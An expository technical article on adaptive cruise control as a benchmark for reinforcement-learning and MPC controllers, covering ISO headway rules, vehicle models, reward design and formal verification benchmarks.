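# Adaptive cruise control as a benchmark for learned driving policies: headway objectives, smoothness penalties and the safety trade-off

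## What adaptive cruise control is and why it is used to test learned controllers

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that holds a car at a speed the driver chooses and slows it when necessary to keep a distance behind the vehicle ahead. Carmakers introduced it in the 1990s. Researchers also use a simulated version of the task as a benchmark for comparing controllers. They train a controller, usually a small neural network, to follow a simulated car, then measure how well it keeps its distance, how smoothly it drives and whether it crashes. A good result is stronger evidence that a learned driving controller is safe when the simulation includes more of the real task.

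*Intelligent transport systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the minimum requirements for real adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems. Under this standard, an ACC system uses the distance to the vehicles ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's settings to command the engine and brakes. Radar, lidar or a camera measures the distance. In one mode the system holds the set speed, and in the other it holds a distance behind the vehicle ahead. It switches automatically to whichever mode gives the lower speed. A fourth edition of the standard is in draft and will replace the 2018 text.

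Both modes fit into one-line formulas, which Shang and Wang (2026), in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, write out. Call the car under control the ego car and the car directly ahead of it the lead car. Then:

- holding a speed: acceleration = k × (set speed − ego speed)
- holding a gap: acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (lead speed − ego speed)

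The k's are gains, constants that set how strongly the car responds. Carmakers keep their control code secret, but Shang and Wang report that gap-holding formulas of this kind, with gains fitted to recorded drives, accurately reproduce the behaviour of commercial ACC cars. A learned controller replaces the second formula. Many versions of the benchmark always have a car ahead, so they leave out the first formula.

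The driver of an ordinary car with ACC remains responsible throughout. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells owners that they are still driving and must monitor the road while such a system accelerates and brakes for them. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 page from the US accident investigators, lists ACC among the features that support an attentive driver and do not replace one. ISO's requirements are also written for an attentive driver, since they do not oblige an ACC system to react to stationary or very slow objects and they let the gap fall temporarily below its minimum when traffic changes.

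The benchmark is stricter than road driving because a simulated controller has no driver to take over, but it is much easier when the simulation supplies the gap as an exact number. Three of ISO's four road tests check whether the car can find and keep the right target at long range, among other vehicles and in a curve, and such a simulation tests none of these abilities.

### Measuring how a car follows

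The gap is the distance in metres from the front of the ego car to the rear of the lead car. The time headway, in seconds, is the gap divided by the ego car's speed. An ego car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 45 m has a time headway of 1.5 s.

Terminology varies between fields. ISO defines the time gap as the gap divided by speed. Traffic engineers use time headway, which Loulizi, Bichiou and Rakha (2019) define in *Steady-State Car-Following Time Gaps* as the time between one front bumper passing a point and the next front bumper passing it. Headway therefore includes the length of the lead car. At 30 m/s, a 45 m gap behind a 4.5 m car gives a time gap of 1.5 s and a headway of 1.65 s. Papers on learned controllers often compute the time gap but call it headway, as *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) does, and Shang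 and Wang use the word in both senses. The car's length adds only 0.15 s at 30 m/s but 0.45 s at 10 m/s, which is enough to distort a comparison between a controller's target and a figure from traffic counts.

ISO permits no selectable time gap shorter than 0.8 s and requires at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 s at speeds above 8 m/s. Loulizi and colleagues recorded seven drivers on a road near Washington and found that their individual average time gaps ranged from 0.97 to 1.86 s at speeds above 108 km/h.

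An adaptive cruise controller usually aims to keep a desired gap, equal to a standstill distance plus the target headway times the ego car's speed. The spacing error is the actual gap minus the desired gap. With a standstill distance of 5 m and a target headway of 1.5 s, the desired gap at 30 m/s is 50 m. The car in the example has a gap of 45 m, so it is 5 m too close and its spacing error is −5 m.

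Time to collision (TTC) is the time until impact if both cars keep their present speeds, calculated as the gap divided by the closing speed. If the lead car in the example is doing 25 m/s, the ego car closes at 5 m/s and the TTC is 9 s. TTC alone does not detect tailgating, because if both cars are doing 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and there is no finite TTC, even with a gap of 3 m and a headway of 0.1 s.

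Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, measured in metres per second cubed, and is the usual measure of how smooth a ride is. If a car travelling at a steady speed takes one second to reach a deceleration of 2 m/s², its jerk is −2 m/s³. If it takes a tenth of a second, the jerk is −20 m/s³.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, used TTC to measure safety, headway to measure efficiency and jerk to measure comfort. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) still bases its reward on these three measures, and *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) also pairs TTC with jerk. Driving instructors treat headway as a safety margin, but Zhu and colleagues count it under efficiency because short headways let a road carry more cars.

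### Reinforcement learning and model predictive control

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, the simulator supplies a *state* every tenth of a second, consisting of the ego car's speed, its speed relative to the lead car, and the gap between them. A *policy* is a function from states to actions, here a small neural network. It takes the state and outputs an *action*, the acceleration for the next step. The simulator then moves both cars and returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that is higher when the car drives better. Control engineers often reverse the reward's sign and call the result a *cost*, which the controller should lower. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a time limit or another end point.

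Training adjusts the network to raise the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards given less weight. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ, the *discount factor*, is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and used ten steps per second, as did Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. With these settings, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 20 seconds away, the full length of Lin and colleagues' episodes, counts for about 13 per cent. A problem that a careless command causes twenty seconds later therefore has little effect on that command's score.

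Two training algorithms recur in this literature. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains an actor network, which outputs the acceleration, together with a critic network, which estimates the discounted future reward. It shifts the actor towards commands with higher estimates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves the policy directly from its own recent runs and limits the size of each change. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) note in *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* that this size was hard to choose in earlier methods of this type.

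The usual alternative to a learned controller is model predictive control (MPC), which needs no training. An MPC controller contains a vehicle model, the equations for how the cars move in response to commands. At each step it finds the sequence of commands with the lowest cost over the next few seconds, applies only the first command, and then plans again from the car's new state.

MPC solves an optimisation problem many times a second, so it needs a fairly powerful onboard computer, while a trained network needs very little computation. But MPC can include hard constraints, such as a minimum gap that no plan may break. Lin and colleagues (2019) pointed out that reinforcement learning could not guarantee such constraints, so they left them out of both controllers to keep the comparison fair. That was reasonable for comparing costs, but it excluded the feature of MPC that matters most for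 safety.

### Why researchers chose this task

Following one car in one lane is about the simplest driving problem that still involves a trade-off between keeping a steady gap and giving a smooth ride. A controller that matches every small change in the lead car's speed keeps its distance but gives a rough ride, while a gentler one lets the gap vary. The controller needs only two or three numbers as input and outputs a single command. Lin and colleagues trained their policy in 37 minutes on a desktop computer.

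The task is also small enough to provide good reference points. If the lead car's motion is known in advance, an optimiser can plan an entire episode at once, and comparing a policy's objective value with that of the plan shows how much the policy could still improve. Few driving tasks allow this comparison. Failure is also easy to identify, since a crash is a gap of zero. Because car following is common, recordings of real traffic contain many human drivers doing the same task.

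Lin and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive cruise control lacks the many variables and complicated cost functions that reinforcement learning is known for handling. The benchmark may therefore understate the method's abilities, and it may also hide weaknesses that appear only when the state is larger.

Learned cruise control predates the current wave of deep learning. In 2011 Charles Desjardins and Brahim Chaib-draa published a policy for cooperative ACC, in which cars also exchange data by radio. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) report in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* that the reward favoured a 2 s headway and the network could only brake, accelerate or do nothing. In an emergency-braking test, they write, its headway error averaged 0.039 s, but its speed oscillated. They suggest penalising changes in acceleration as one remedy. Later in the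 2010s other groups applied Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and one version learned from a human driver's demonstrations. The task now commonly combines a headway objective with a smoothness penalty.

### Three uses of the benchmark

Control engineers use ACC to measure how close a learned policy comes to the best possible one. Lin and colleagues gave DDPG and MPC the same vehicle model and the same cost function, which weighted spacing error, commanded acceleration and jerk equally. They then tested both controllers in a far more detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius to see how each performed when its model was wrong. The cost function has no separate term for a crash, so a near-optimal score is evidence of good tracking and smoothness, but only indirect evidence of safety.

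Traffic researchers compare learned policies with human drivers. Zhu and colleagues took 1,341 car-following events, each longer than 15 seconds, from recordings of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Each episode starts from a recorded situation and replays the lead car's real speed, while the policy replaces the human driver of the following car. They did not want the policy purely to imitate people, because people may not drive optimally and may not want a car that drives as they do. Replaying real speeds makes the test more realistic than using a lead car at constant speed. But the recordings cover only about 500 metres of road and 45 minutes of one congested afternoon in April 2005, so the test omits emergencies outside that sample.

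Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a given network never causes a crash from any starting state in a stated range. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe ACC as a common safety benchmark for neural-network control. Many proof tools cover only a limited time, often seconds. Teuber and colleagues argue that a cruise controller's safety must not depend on the length of the trip, so they seek proofs without a time limit. In return, they accept a simpler model with two variables, distance and relative speed, and a lead car that never changes speed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses ACC as one of three tasks for a method that finds and repairs unsafe behaviour in a trained controller.

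The closest thing to a single official ACC benchmark comes from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) records that every round of the competition's neural-network category up to then had included an ACC problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the 2025 problem, which has a set speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.4 s, a lead car that brakes abruptly, and a network with five layers of 20 units. Entrants must prove properties of this ready-made network, and the problem includes no reward function for training a new one.

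The other studies each choose their own lead car, limits and reward. Lin and colleagues set a target headway of 1 s and allowed accelerations from −3 to 2 m/s². Zhu and colleagues derived their preferred headway from the recordings of human driving and allowed −3 to 3 m/s². The policy in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* picks one of seven whole-number accelerations once a second. Crash rates and comfort scores from these set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

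## The state, the actions and the model of the car

Much of the difference between these set-ups lies in the vehicle model, whose equations determine what the state can contain, how quickly the ego car responds to a command and how hard it can brake. Three models show how widely these properties vary. Figures marked "own calculation" follow from the published equations and do not appear in the papers.

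### Three models of one task

Lin and colleagues describe the task with three numbers: the spacing error e, the speed difference w (lead speed minus ego speed) and the ego car's actual acceleration a. The policy outputs a commanded acceleration u.

The actual gap changes at the rate w. The desired gap changes at the rate h × a, where h is the target headway, because the standstill distance is constant. With h = 1 s and a lag τ = 0.1 s, the equations are:

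- de/dt = w − h × a
- dw/dt = −a
- da/dt = (u − a) / τ

The second equation assumes that the lead car keeps a constant speed. The third is a first-order lag, in which the actual acceleration moves towards the command quickly at first and then more slowly, covering about 63 per cent of the difference in time τ. Lin and colleagues set τ to 0.1 s after running three standard US driving schedules on their detailed Prius simulation. The runs gave lags of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.13 s. The policy issues a new command between −3 and 2 m/s² every 0.1 s.

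Suppose the ego car is 5 m too far back, the lead car is 5 m/s faster, the ego car is not yet accelerating and the policy commands 2 m/s². After one step of 0.1 s (own calculation):

- the ego car's acceleration has risen from 0 to 1.26 m/s²
- the speed difference has fallen from 5 to 4.93 m/s
- the spacing error has grown from 5 to 5.42 m

Because the lead car is still pulling away, the error keeps growing for about 1.6 s, until the speed difference has fallen to 2 m/s. Accelerating is the right response, but it improves the spacing only later, so training a policy only on the next reward would do little to favor it.

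The result also depends on the numerical method. Lin and colleagues use fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a standard way of stepping equations forward in time, which gives 1.25 m/s² for this step. The simpler forward Euler method, which applies the initial rate of change to the whole step, would give 2 m/s² and remove the lag (own calculation).

Teuber and colleagues use only two numbers, the gap g and the speed difference w, and let the car's acceleration change instantly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* reuses this model with a fixed step of 0.1 s:

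- next g = g + 0.1 × w + 0.005 × r
- next w = w + 0.1 × r

Here r is the relative acceleration, which can take any value from −100 to 100 m/s². The lead car keeps a constant speed, so a positive r means the ego car is braking. Teuber and colleagues allow at most 0.1 s between commands and check their networks for gaps up to 100 m and speed differences up to 200 m/s in either direction.

The ARCH-COMP model tracks the two cars separately. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give each car a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which makes six state variables in all:

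- dx/dt = v
- dv/dt = a
- da/dt = −2a + 2u − 0.0001 × v²

The terms −2a + 2u give a lag of 0.5 s. The last term is air drag, which lowers the acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s (own calculation). Every 0.1 s, the policy receives the set speed, the target time gap, the ego speed, the distance between the cars and the speed difference. The competition uses forward Euler for tools that need discrete steps. The error is modest with a lag this long, since after 0.1 s the acceleration reaches 20 per cent of a new command instead of 18 per cent (own calculation).

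| | Spacing-error model | Relative-motion model | ARCH-COMP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Spacing error (m), speed difference (m/s), ego acceleration (m/s²) | Gap (m), speed difference (m/s) | Position (m), speed (m/s) and acceleration (m/s²) of each car |
| Command limits | −3 to 2 m/s² | −100 to 100 m/s² | No figure in the problem statement |
| Control interval | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Response to a command | Lag of 0.1 s | Immediate | Lag of 0.5 s, slight drag |
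| Lead car | Constant speed | Constant speed | Brakes on a command of −2 m/s² |
| Does the state reveal a crash? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the state give the time headway? | No | No | Yes |

### The missing speed

The state in the spacing-error model leaves out the ego car's speed. The gap equals the spacing error plus the standstill distance plus the headway times the speed, so the state alone does not determine the gap or whether the cars have collided.

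Lin and colleagues give no value for the standstill distance. Assume 2 m, and take a state with a spacing error of −10 m, equal speeds and no acceleration (own calculation):

- at 30 m/s, the gap is 22 m
- at 10 m/s, the gap is 2 m
- at 5 m/s, the formula gives −3 m, so the cars have already collided

The policy receives the same three numbers in all three cases and outputs the same command.

Leaving the ego car's speed out of the state does no harm under Lin and colleagues' cost function, which counts only spacing error, commanded acceleration and jerk. The best command under that function does not depend on speed, and a smaller state makes learning easier. But a designer who wanted to penalise crashes, or to end an episode when one happens, would have to track speed separately. The model also does not stop the ego car from reversing. In the detailed Prius simulation, engine power limits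 acceleration at high speed, and the policy cannot anticipate this because it has no speed input.

The policy in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (Hart, Okhrin and Treiber, 2021) receives the car's speed and acceleration, the gap to the car ahead and the speed difference between the two cars. These four inputs are enough to calculate the spacing error and the time headway, and to detect a crash.

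The relative-motion model includes the gap but still omits the ego car's speed. Two cars travelling 1 m apart at equal speeds are in the same state at 5 m/s as at 40 m/s, and the model counts both cases as safe. This is correct if the lead car never brakes, as the model assumes, but on a road the faster pair would be in much greater danger.

### Brakes ten times stronger than gravity

A car braking at a constant rate b needs a distance of c² / (2b) to cancel a closing speed c. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, that distance is 4.5 m at the relative-motion model's limit of 100 m/s² and about 56 m under hard braking of 8 m/s² (own calculation). Hart and colleagues put the braking limit on a dry road at about 9 m/s².

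This changes which situations are recoverable. The losing set contains the states from which no allowed action can prevent a collision. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, a car approaching at closing speed c is outside this set if its gap exceeds c² / 200. At a gap of 100 m, closing speeds up to 141 m/s, or about 509 km/h, are therefore recoverable in the model. With braking of 8 m/s², the limit would be 40 m/s. Only about 28 per cent of the approaching states within 100 m that are recoverable in the model would remain so with the weaker brakes (own calculation).

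Teuber and colleagues write the braking limit as a symbol, so their proof method works with 8 m/s² as well as 100 m/s². But a proof about a network that can brake at 100 m/s² does not carry over to a car with ordinary brakes. Someone would have to train and check a network under the realistic limit.

The wide speed range also makes the input coarse. The controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* divide the state space into cells and give one command for each cell. Each dimension has 81 evenly spaced thresholds, covering 205 m of gap and 410 m/s of speed difference, so each cell is about 2.5 m by 5 m/s (own calculation). A car closing at 1 m/s can therefore receive the same command as one closing at 4 m/s, even though the difference matters in ordinary traffic.

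### Delay, lag and the policy's inputs

Real cars respond to commands with both a lag and a delay. With a lag, the acceleration starts to change at once but takes time to reach the commanded value, whereas with a delay it doesn't change at first. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) writes a delay as a(t) = u(t − τ) and treats the first-order lag as an approximation to it.

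Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the present state and action determine what happens next. A delay violates this assumption because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) explains, the next state then depends on an earlier action. Two cars can have the same gap and speed difference while one is about to brake and the other is about to accelerate, because their earlier commands have not yet taken effect. A policy that receives only the gap and the speed difference cannot distinguish between them.

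Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a kinematic model, in which the car's acceleration equals the command immediately. They then tested it on a dynamic model with a delay of 0.2 s, a lag of 0.5 s, or both. The task was to hold a fixed distance behind a lead car travelling at 30 m/s. The ego car started at 27.5 m/s with a spacing error of 2.5 m, and its acceleration was limited to ±2.6 m/s².

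The delay alone degraded the policy's performance slightly. The lag alone degraded it more, and the spacing error took longer to settle near zero. With both, the error kept oscillating between −0.22 and 0.73 m.

The researchers then trained new policies on the dynamic models and gave them extra inputs:

- for the delay, the commands from the previous two steps, which had not yet taken effect
- for the lag, the car's actual acceleration
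- for both together, all three of these numbers

The new policies came close to the solutions that dynamic programming found on a grid of possible states. The comparison is inexact because the coarse grid left errors of about 0.5 m in two of those solutions. The policies that had to handle a delay needed 128 units per layer instead of 64, and 1.5 million training steps instead of 1 million.

The study shows that training on the wrong vehicle model can spoil an otherwise good policy. It does not show how much the extra inputs contributed, because the new policies had those inputs and were also trained on a more realistic model. A policy trained on the dynamic model with only the original inputs would have separated the two effects. The oscillations do not show a safety failure either, since they stayed below 1 m in a gentle test.

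The same delay and lag would matter much more in an emergency. At a closing speed of 30 m/s and braking of 8 m/s², they add about 20 m to the 56 m that an instant response would need (own calculation).

Experiments on real vehicles also support modelling how the vehicle responds to commands. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), a policy trained without a model of the steering and powertrain response drove significantly slower on the real vehicle and started to steer later than one trained with it. *TARC* (2025) handles a transmission delay of about 80 ms on a small remote-controlled car by adding the last three actions to the state, which grows from six numbers to twelve. The car-following policy in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) also receives its previous acceleration command.

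The ARCH-COMP network receives neither its previous command nor the car's actual acceleration, although its vehicle model has the same 0.5 s lag as the one in the kinematic study. For the same five inputs, the network must therefore give the same command whether the car is braking hard or not braking at all, though this does not prove that it performs badly.

### Choosing the commands

Deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with a neural network, can only choose from a fixed list of actions. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that they work well with a few actions but can fail when the action is a continuous quantity. DDPG can choose continuous actions.

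*Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that most papers using fixed lists of actions divided steering and acceleration into three to nine options each. When a policy controls both, the number of combinations grows quickly with finer divisions, and nine options for each already make 81. Cruise control has only one command, so dividing it more finely adds far fewer actions.

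A short list of acceleration commands makes smooth driving difficult. The policy in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* has only whole-number commands. To average 0.4 m/s², it must choose +1 in two steps out of five and 0 in the others (own calculation), which causes a series of small jolts.

The most direct comparison of discrete and continuous actions comes from simulated spacecraft. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), continuous actions gave the smoothest paths, and policies with as many as 101 discrete actions still switched frequently between values. Discrete actions could produce the best behaviour in an inspection task, but continuous actions worked better for docking, which needs finer adjustments. Following a car at a steady gap also needs constant fine adjustment, so the docking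 result is probably more relevant.

The range of accelerations a policy can command matters more for safety than the number of options it has. Hart and colleagues criticise earlier learned car-following models for excluding full braking, which makes them suitable only for situations that are not safety-critical. Their own policy can command anything from −9 to 2 m/s². From 30 m/s, a car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² needs 150 m to stop, while one that can brake at 9 m/s² needs 50 m (own calculation). The narrower range is reasonable for a comfort system with an attentive driver who can take over, but in a simulation without a driver it makes some crashes unavoidable, however well the policy has learned.

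The network of Hart and colleagues outputs a number between −1 and 1, which they convert to an acceleration between −9 and 2 m/s². They multiply the output by 9 and cap the result at 2 m/s², so that an output of zero means no acceleration. Stretching the output evenly over the range would turn zero into braking at 3.5 m/s² (own calculation).

A policy can also control jerk instead of acceleration, which makes a limit on jerk easy to enforce but slows the car's response. With jerk limited to 10 m/s³, a car needs 0.8 s to go from no braking to braking at 8 m/s² (own calculation). *Comfort by Construction* (2026) tested jerk control in policies that also steer, and found that it was simple to constrain but that more direct control worked better for avoiding obstacles precisely. This evidence mostly concerns steering, but the delay it describes would affect braking too.

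### How the lead car moves

The problem is easier to analyse mathematically when the lead car drives at constant speed. Lin and colleagues point out in their kinematic study that the ego car has no information about how the lead car will accelerate, and that without it there is no exact optimal solution to compare against. They report that policies trained behind a constant-speed car also performed acceptably behind a lead car that changed speed, but they do not show those results.

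In their comparison with MPC, Lin and colleagues trained their policy behind a car moving at constant speed and tested it with three US driving schedules. One of these, US06, represents aggressive driving and contains accelerations well outside the ego car's range of −3 to 2 m/s², so no policy could have matched them.

Hart and colleagues argue that a policy trained on a recorded trace or a standard schedule is weak in situations missing from that data. They generate the lead car's speed with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random path that keeps returning towards an average, with settings chosen to resemble real drivers. This provides unlimited training data, but a process fitted to ordinary driving will still produce few emergencies unless the designer adds them.

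The ARCH-COMP problem includes sudden braking, but the test is mild. The lead car starts at about 32 m/s and slows to about 23 m/s during the 5 s that the competition examines. If the ego car commanded no acceleration, the distance would fall from at least 79 m to about 67 m, still well above the roughly 52 m that the problem requires (own calculation). A network can therefore pass without reacting to the lead car, as long as it does not make the ego car speed up too much.

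### Where episodes start

Starting states determine which situations a policy is trained on. Lin and colleagues draw them evenly from spacing errors of −5 to 5 m, speed differences of −5 to 5 m/s and accelerations of −3 to 2 m/s², and describe these ranges as normal car following. At 30 m/s, even a car that starts 5 m too close and closing at 5 m/s has a gap of at least 25 m and can avoid a collision by braking at about 0.5 m/s² (own calculation). The policy is therefore trained on almost no emergencies at motorway speed.

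The kinematic study used a single starting state for its main results. Later tests with other starting states showed a similar loss of performance when the policy was moved to the dynamic model, so that finding does not depend on the original starting state.

A verification proof must cover every state in a chosen set of starting states. In the narrow ARCH-COMP set, each car's speed varies by only 0.2 m/s, the ego car's position by 1 m and the lead car's by 20 m. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* covers about 96 per cent of the approaching states outside the losing set, up to a chosen maximum gap. This is a far broader test, although the unrealistic brakes make many of its states irrelevant to real cars.

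Researchers can also choose starting states to expose weaknesses. Teuber and colleagues retrained one network, starting about 13 per cent of its runs in regions where their verifier had found unsafe commands. Such regions may be too rare for random starts to reach often.

### What all three models leave out

All three models supply the exact gap and speed difference, so they leave out perception. They also have only one lane and no steering. Some newer work combines lane decisions with acceleration control. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) pairs a discrete choice of lane with a continuous acceleration, while *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* makes lane decisions every 2 s and sets the acceleration every 0.1 s.

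None of the models includes a third car that could cut in. Lin and colleagues simulate the situation just after a cut-in by starting some test episodes with a spacing error between −20 and −10 m. This tests whether the policy can recover from a short gap, but not whether it can anticipate the manoeuvre or how it behaves when the gap suddenly shrinks mid-episode.

Road friction is missing too, so the braking limit stays the same throughout. If a slippery road halved the available braking from 8 to 4 m/s², the distance needed to cancel a closing speed of 30 m/s would double to about 112 m (own calculation). Even the detailed Prius simulation assumes a flat road.

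Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, study policies that face different conditions in the real world than in their simulator. They train a policy in many simulated environments that respond differently to the same actions. Suppose two environments, such as a dry road and a wet one, can produce the same state but call for different actions, and choosing the wrong action reduces future reward by at least δ. Han and Feng prove that a policy that cannot tell the environments apart must lose at least δ/2 in one of them, however much data it trains on.

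Their remedy is to estimate the environment from a sample of its past responses to actions and give the policy that estimate as an extra input. The policy acts more cautiously while the estimate is uncertain.

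## The headway objective and how far a time headway protects

The usual rule for the desired gap, which makes it grow with speed, follows from a simple braking problem. Two cars travel at the same speed v and have equally strong brakes. The lead car brakes to a stop, and the ego car starts braking ρ seconds later. Once they brake, both cars need the same distance to stop, so the gap shrinks only by the distance the ego car covers before it reacts, which is v × ρ. To finish with a standstill distance d₀ between them, the cars must start with:

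- gap = d₀ + ρ × v

This is the constant-headway rule with the target headway set to the reaction time. A longer target leaves a margin for slower reactions or weaker brakes.

A constant distance does not give this margin at high speed. A gap of 30 m is a headway of 3 s at 10 m/s, 1 s at 30 m/s and 0.75 s at 40 m/s. Lin and colleagues used a constant distance in their kinematic study, where the lead car always drove at 30 m/s and the choice made little difference. They switched to a constant headway for the comparison with MPC because it suits real driving better.

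The rule can even guarantee safety under ideal conditions. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, analyse the standard gap-holding formula, which sets the acceleration a to k₁ × e + k₂ × w, where e is the spacing error and w the speed difference. With a target headway h, the error changes at the rate w − h × a. If k₂ equals 1/h, the terms containing w cancel, leaving:

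- de/dt = −h × k₁ × e

The error then shrinks towards zero whatever the lead car does, and it never changes sign. A car that starts at or beyond its desired gap therefore never gets closer than its desired gap, as long as the lead car does not reverse. If the car starts too close, the outcome can depend on the starting speeds and on how the lead car moves.

The proof of this formula assumes that the car can reach any acceleration instantly. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, an ego car with a 1 s headway must brake at up to 7.8 m/s² to follow the formula (own calculation). Many learned controllers cannot command more than 3 m/s². *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) warns that such limits can make a car-following model unstable or even cause collisions.

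### Turning the headway into a reward

The simplest reward is a penalty on the spacing error. Lin and colleagues divide the error by 15 m, take very nearly its absolute value and give it a weight of one third. Each metre of error adds about 0.022 to the penalty per step, whether the car is too close or too far back. With a standstill distance of 2 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the desired gap is 12 m, so touching the lead car brings the same penalty as following 24 m behind it (own calculation).

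MPC designers more often square the error. Lin and colleagues avoided this because squared penalties leave learned policies with significant steady-state errors, so the car settles at slightly the wrong gap. A likely reason is that a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. Before weighting, an error of 0.15 m gives a penalty of 0.01 in the absolute form but 0.0001 in the squared form (own calculation), which is small enough to be hidden by the critic network's estimation errors. Squaring gives the policy a stronger reason to correct large errors, since doubling the error quadruples the penalty. But like the absolute form, it penalizes a gap that is too short no more than one that is too long by the same amount.

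Zhu and colleagues based their headway reward on human driving. They fitted a log-normal curve, which rises steeply and then falls off slowly, to the headways in their recordings. The reward for a headway x is the height of this curve:

- reward = exp(−(ln x − 0.4226)² / (2 × 0.4365²)) / (x × 0.4365 × √(2π))

The policy earns most, about 0.66, at a headway of 1.26 s. On either side the reward falls towards zero but never becomes negative (own calculation):

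| Headway | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.003 |
| 0.5 s | 0.07 |
| 0.9 s | 0.49 |
| 1.26 s | 0.66 |
| 1.8 s | 0.47 |
| 3 s | 0.09 |

Zhu and colleagues note that Germany recommends a headway of 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s, yet their reward is slightly higher at 0.9 s than at 1.8 s. The reward peaks at 1.26 s, while the fitted distribution of human headways has a median of 1.53 s and about two-thirds of its headways exceed 1.26 s (own calculation). The policy therefore learns to follow more closely than most of the recorded driving.

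Below about 0.3 s, the headway reward is so close to zero that it barely distinguishes a very short gap from a crash. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a term, log(TTC/7), which applies whenever the time to collision (TTC) is below 7 s and falls without limit as the TTC approaches zero. They chose 7 s because about 10 per cent of the TTC values in the recordings were lower.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* still uses the same curve with the same two parameters. It multiplies the headway reward by 3 when the passenger asks for fast driving and by 1.5 for comfort, and it lowers the TTC limit to 2 s. In fast mode, at the best headway, the headway reward outweighs the TTC penalty until the TTC drops to about 0.7 s (own calculation).

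They also add the lead car's length to the gap before dividing by speed, which matches traffic engineers' definition of headway. But in slow urban traffic at 4 m/s, an ego car touching the rear of a 5 m car has a headway of 1.25 s, which earns almost the maximum headway reward (own calculation). A large separate collision penalty has to offset this reward.

A designer can also reward any headway within a band, such as 1.5 to 2.2 s, instead of one best value. The reward is the same throughout the band, so small corrections there earn nothing extra, which helps the policy drive smoothly. The policy loses the reward when the car is too close or too far back. If the loss is the same everywhere outside the band, a headway of 1.4 s is penalized as much as one of 0.1 s, and the reward doesn't indicate which way to adjust. The penalty therefore needs to grow as the headway gets further from the band.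 A separate safety component can also enforce the band.

Another option is a term for the rate at which the headway changes. For a headway H, an ego speed v and an ego acceleration a, the rate is:

- dH/dt = (w − H × a) / v

The policy earns reward for increasing the headway when the car is too close and for reducing it when the car is too far back. This gives the policy fast feedback. Suppose a car at 30 m/s has a headway of 1.5 s and is closing at 5 m/s, so its headway is falling by 0.17 s every second. Braking at 2 m/s² immediately cuts this to 0.07 s every second (own calculation), although the headway itself takes longer to recover. But a rate term can't replace a headway target, because a car that holds a steady headway of 0.1 s has a rate of zero and the term alone would not penalise it.

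### A headway that adapts to conditions

Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, replace the time-to-collision (TTC) term with a headway threshold that changes with the gap and the lead car's speed. They argue that TTC does not detect tailgating when the two cars travel at similar speeds.

Their threshold comes from the highest speed at which the ego car could still slow to the lead car's present speed within the gap. With braking at 3 m/s², a gap g and a lead speed v_lead:

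- highest speed = v_lead + √(2 × 3 × g)
- threshold headway = g / highest speed

The policy receives a penalty of log(headway / threshold) when its headway is below the threshold. It receives no penalty above the threshold, so Liu and colleagues keep the log-normal curve to handle a car that is too far back.

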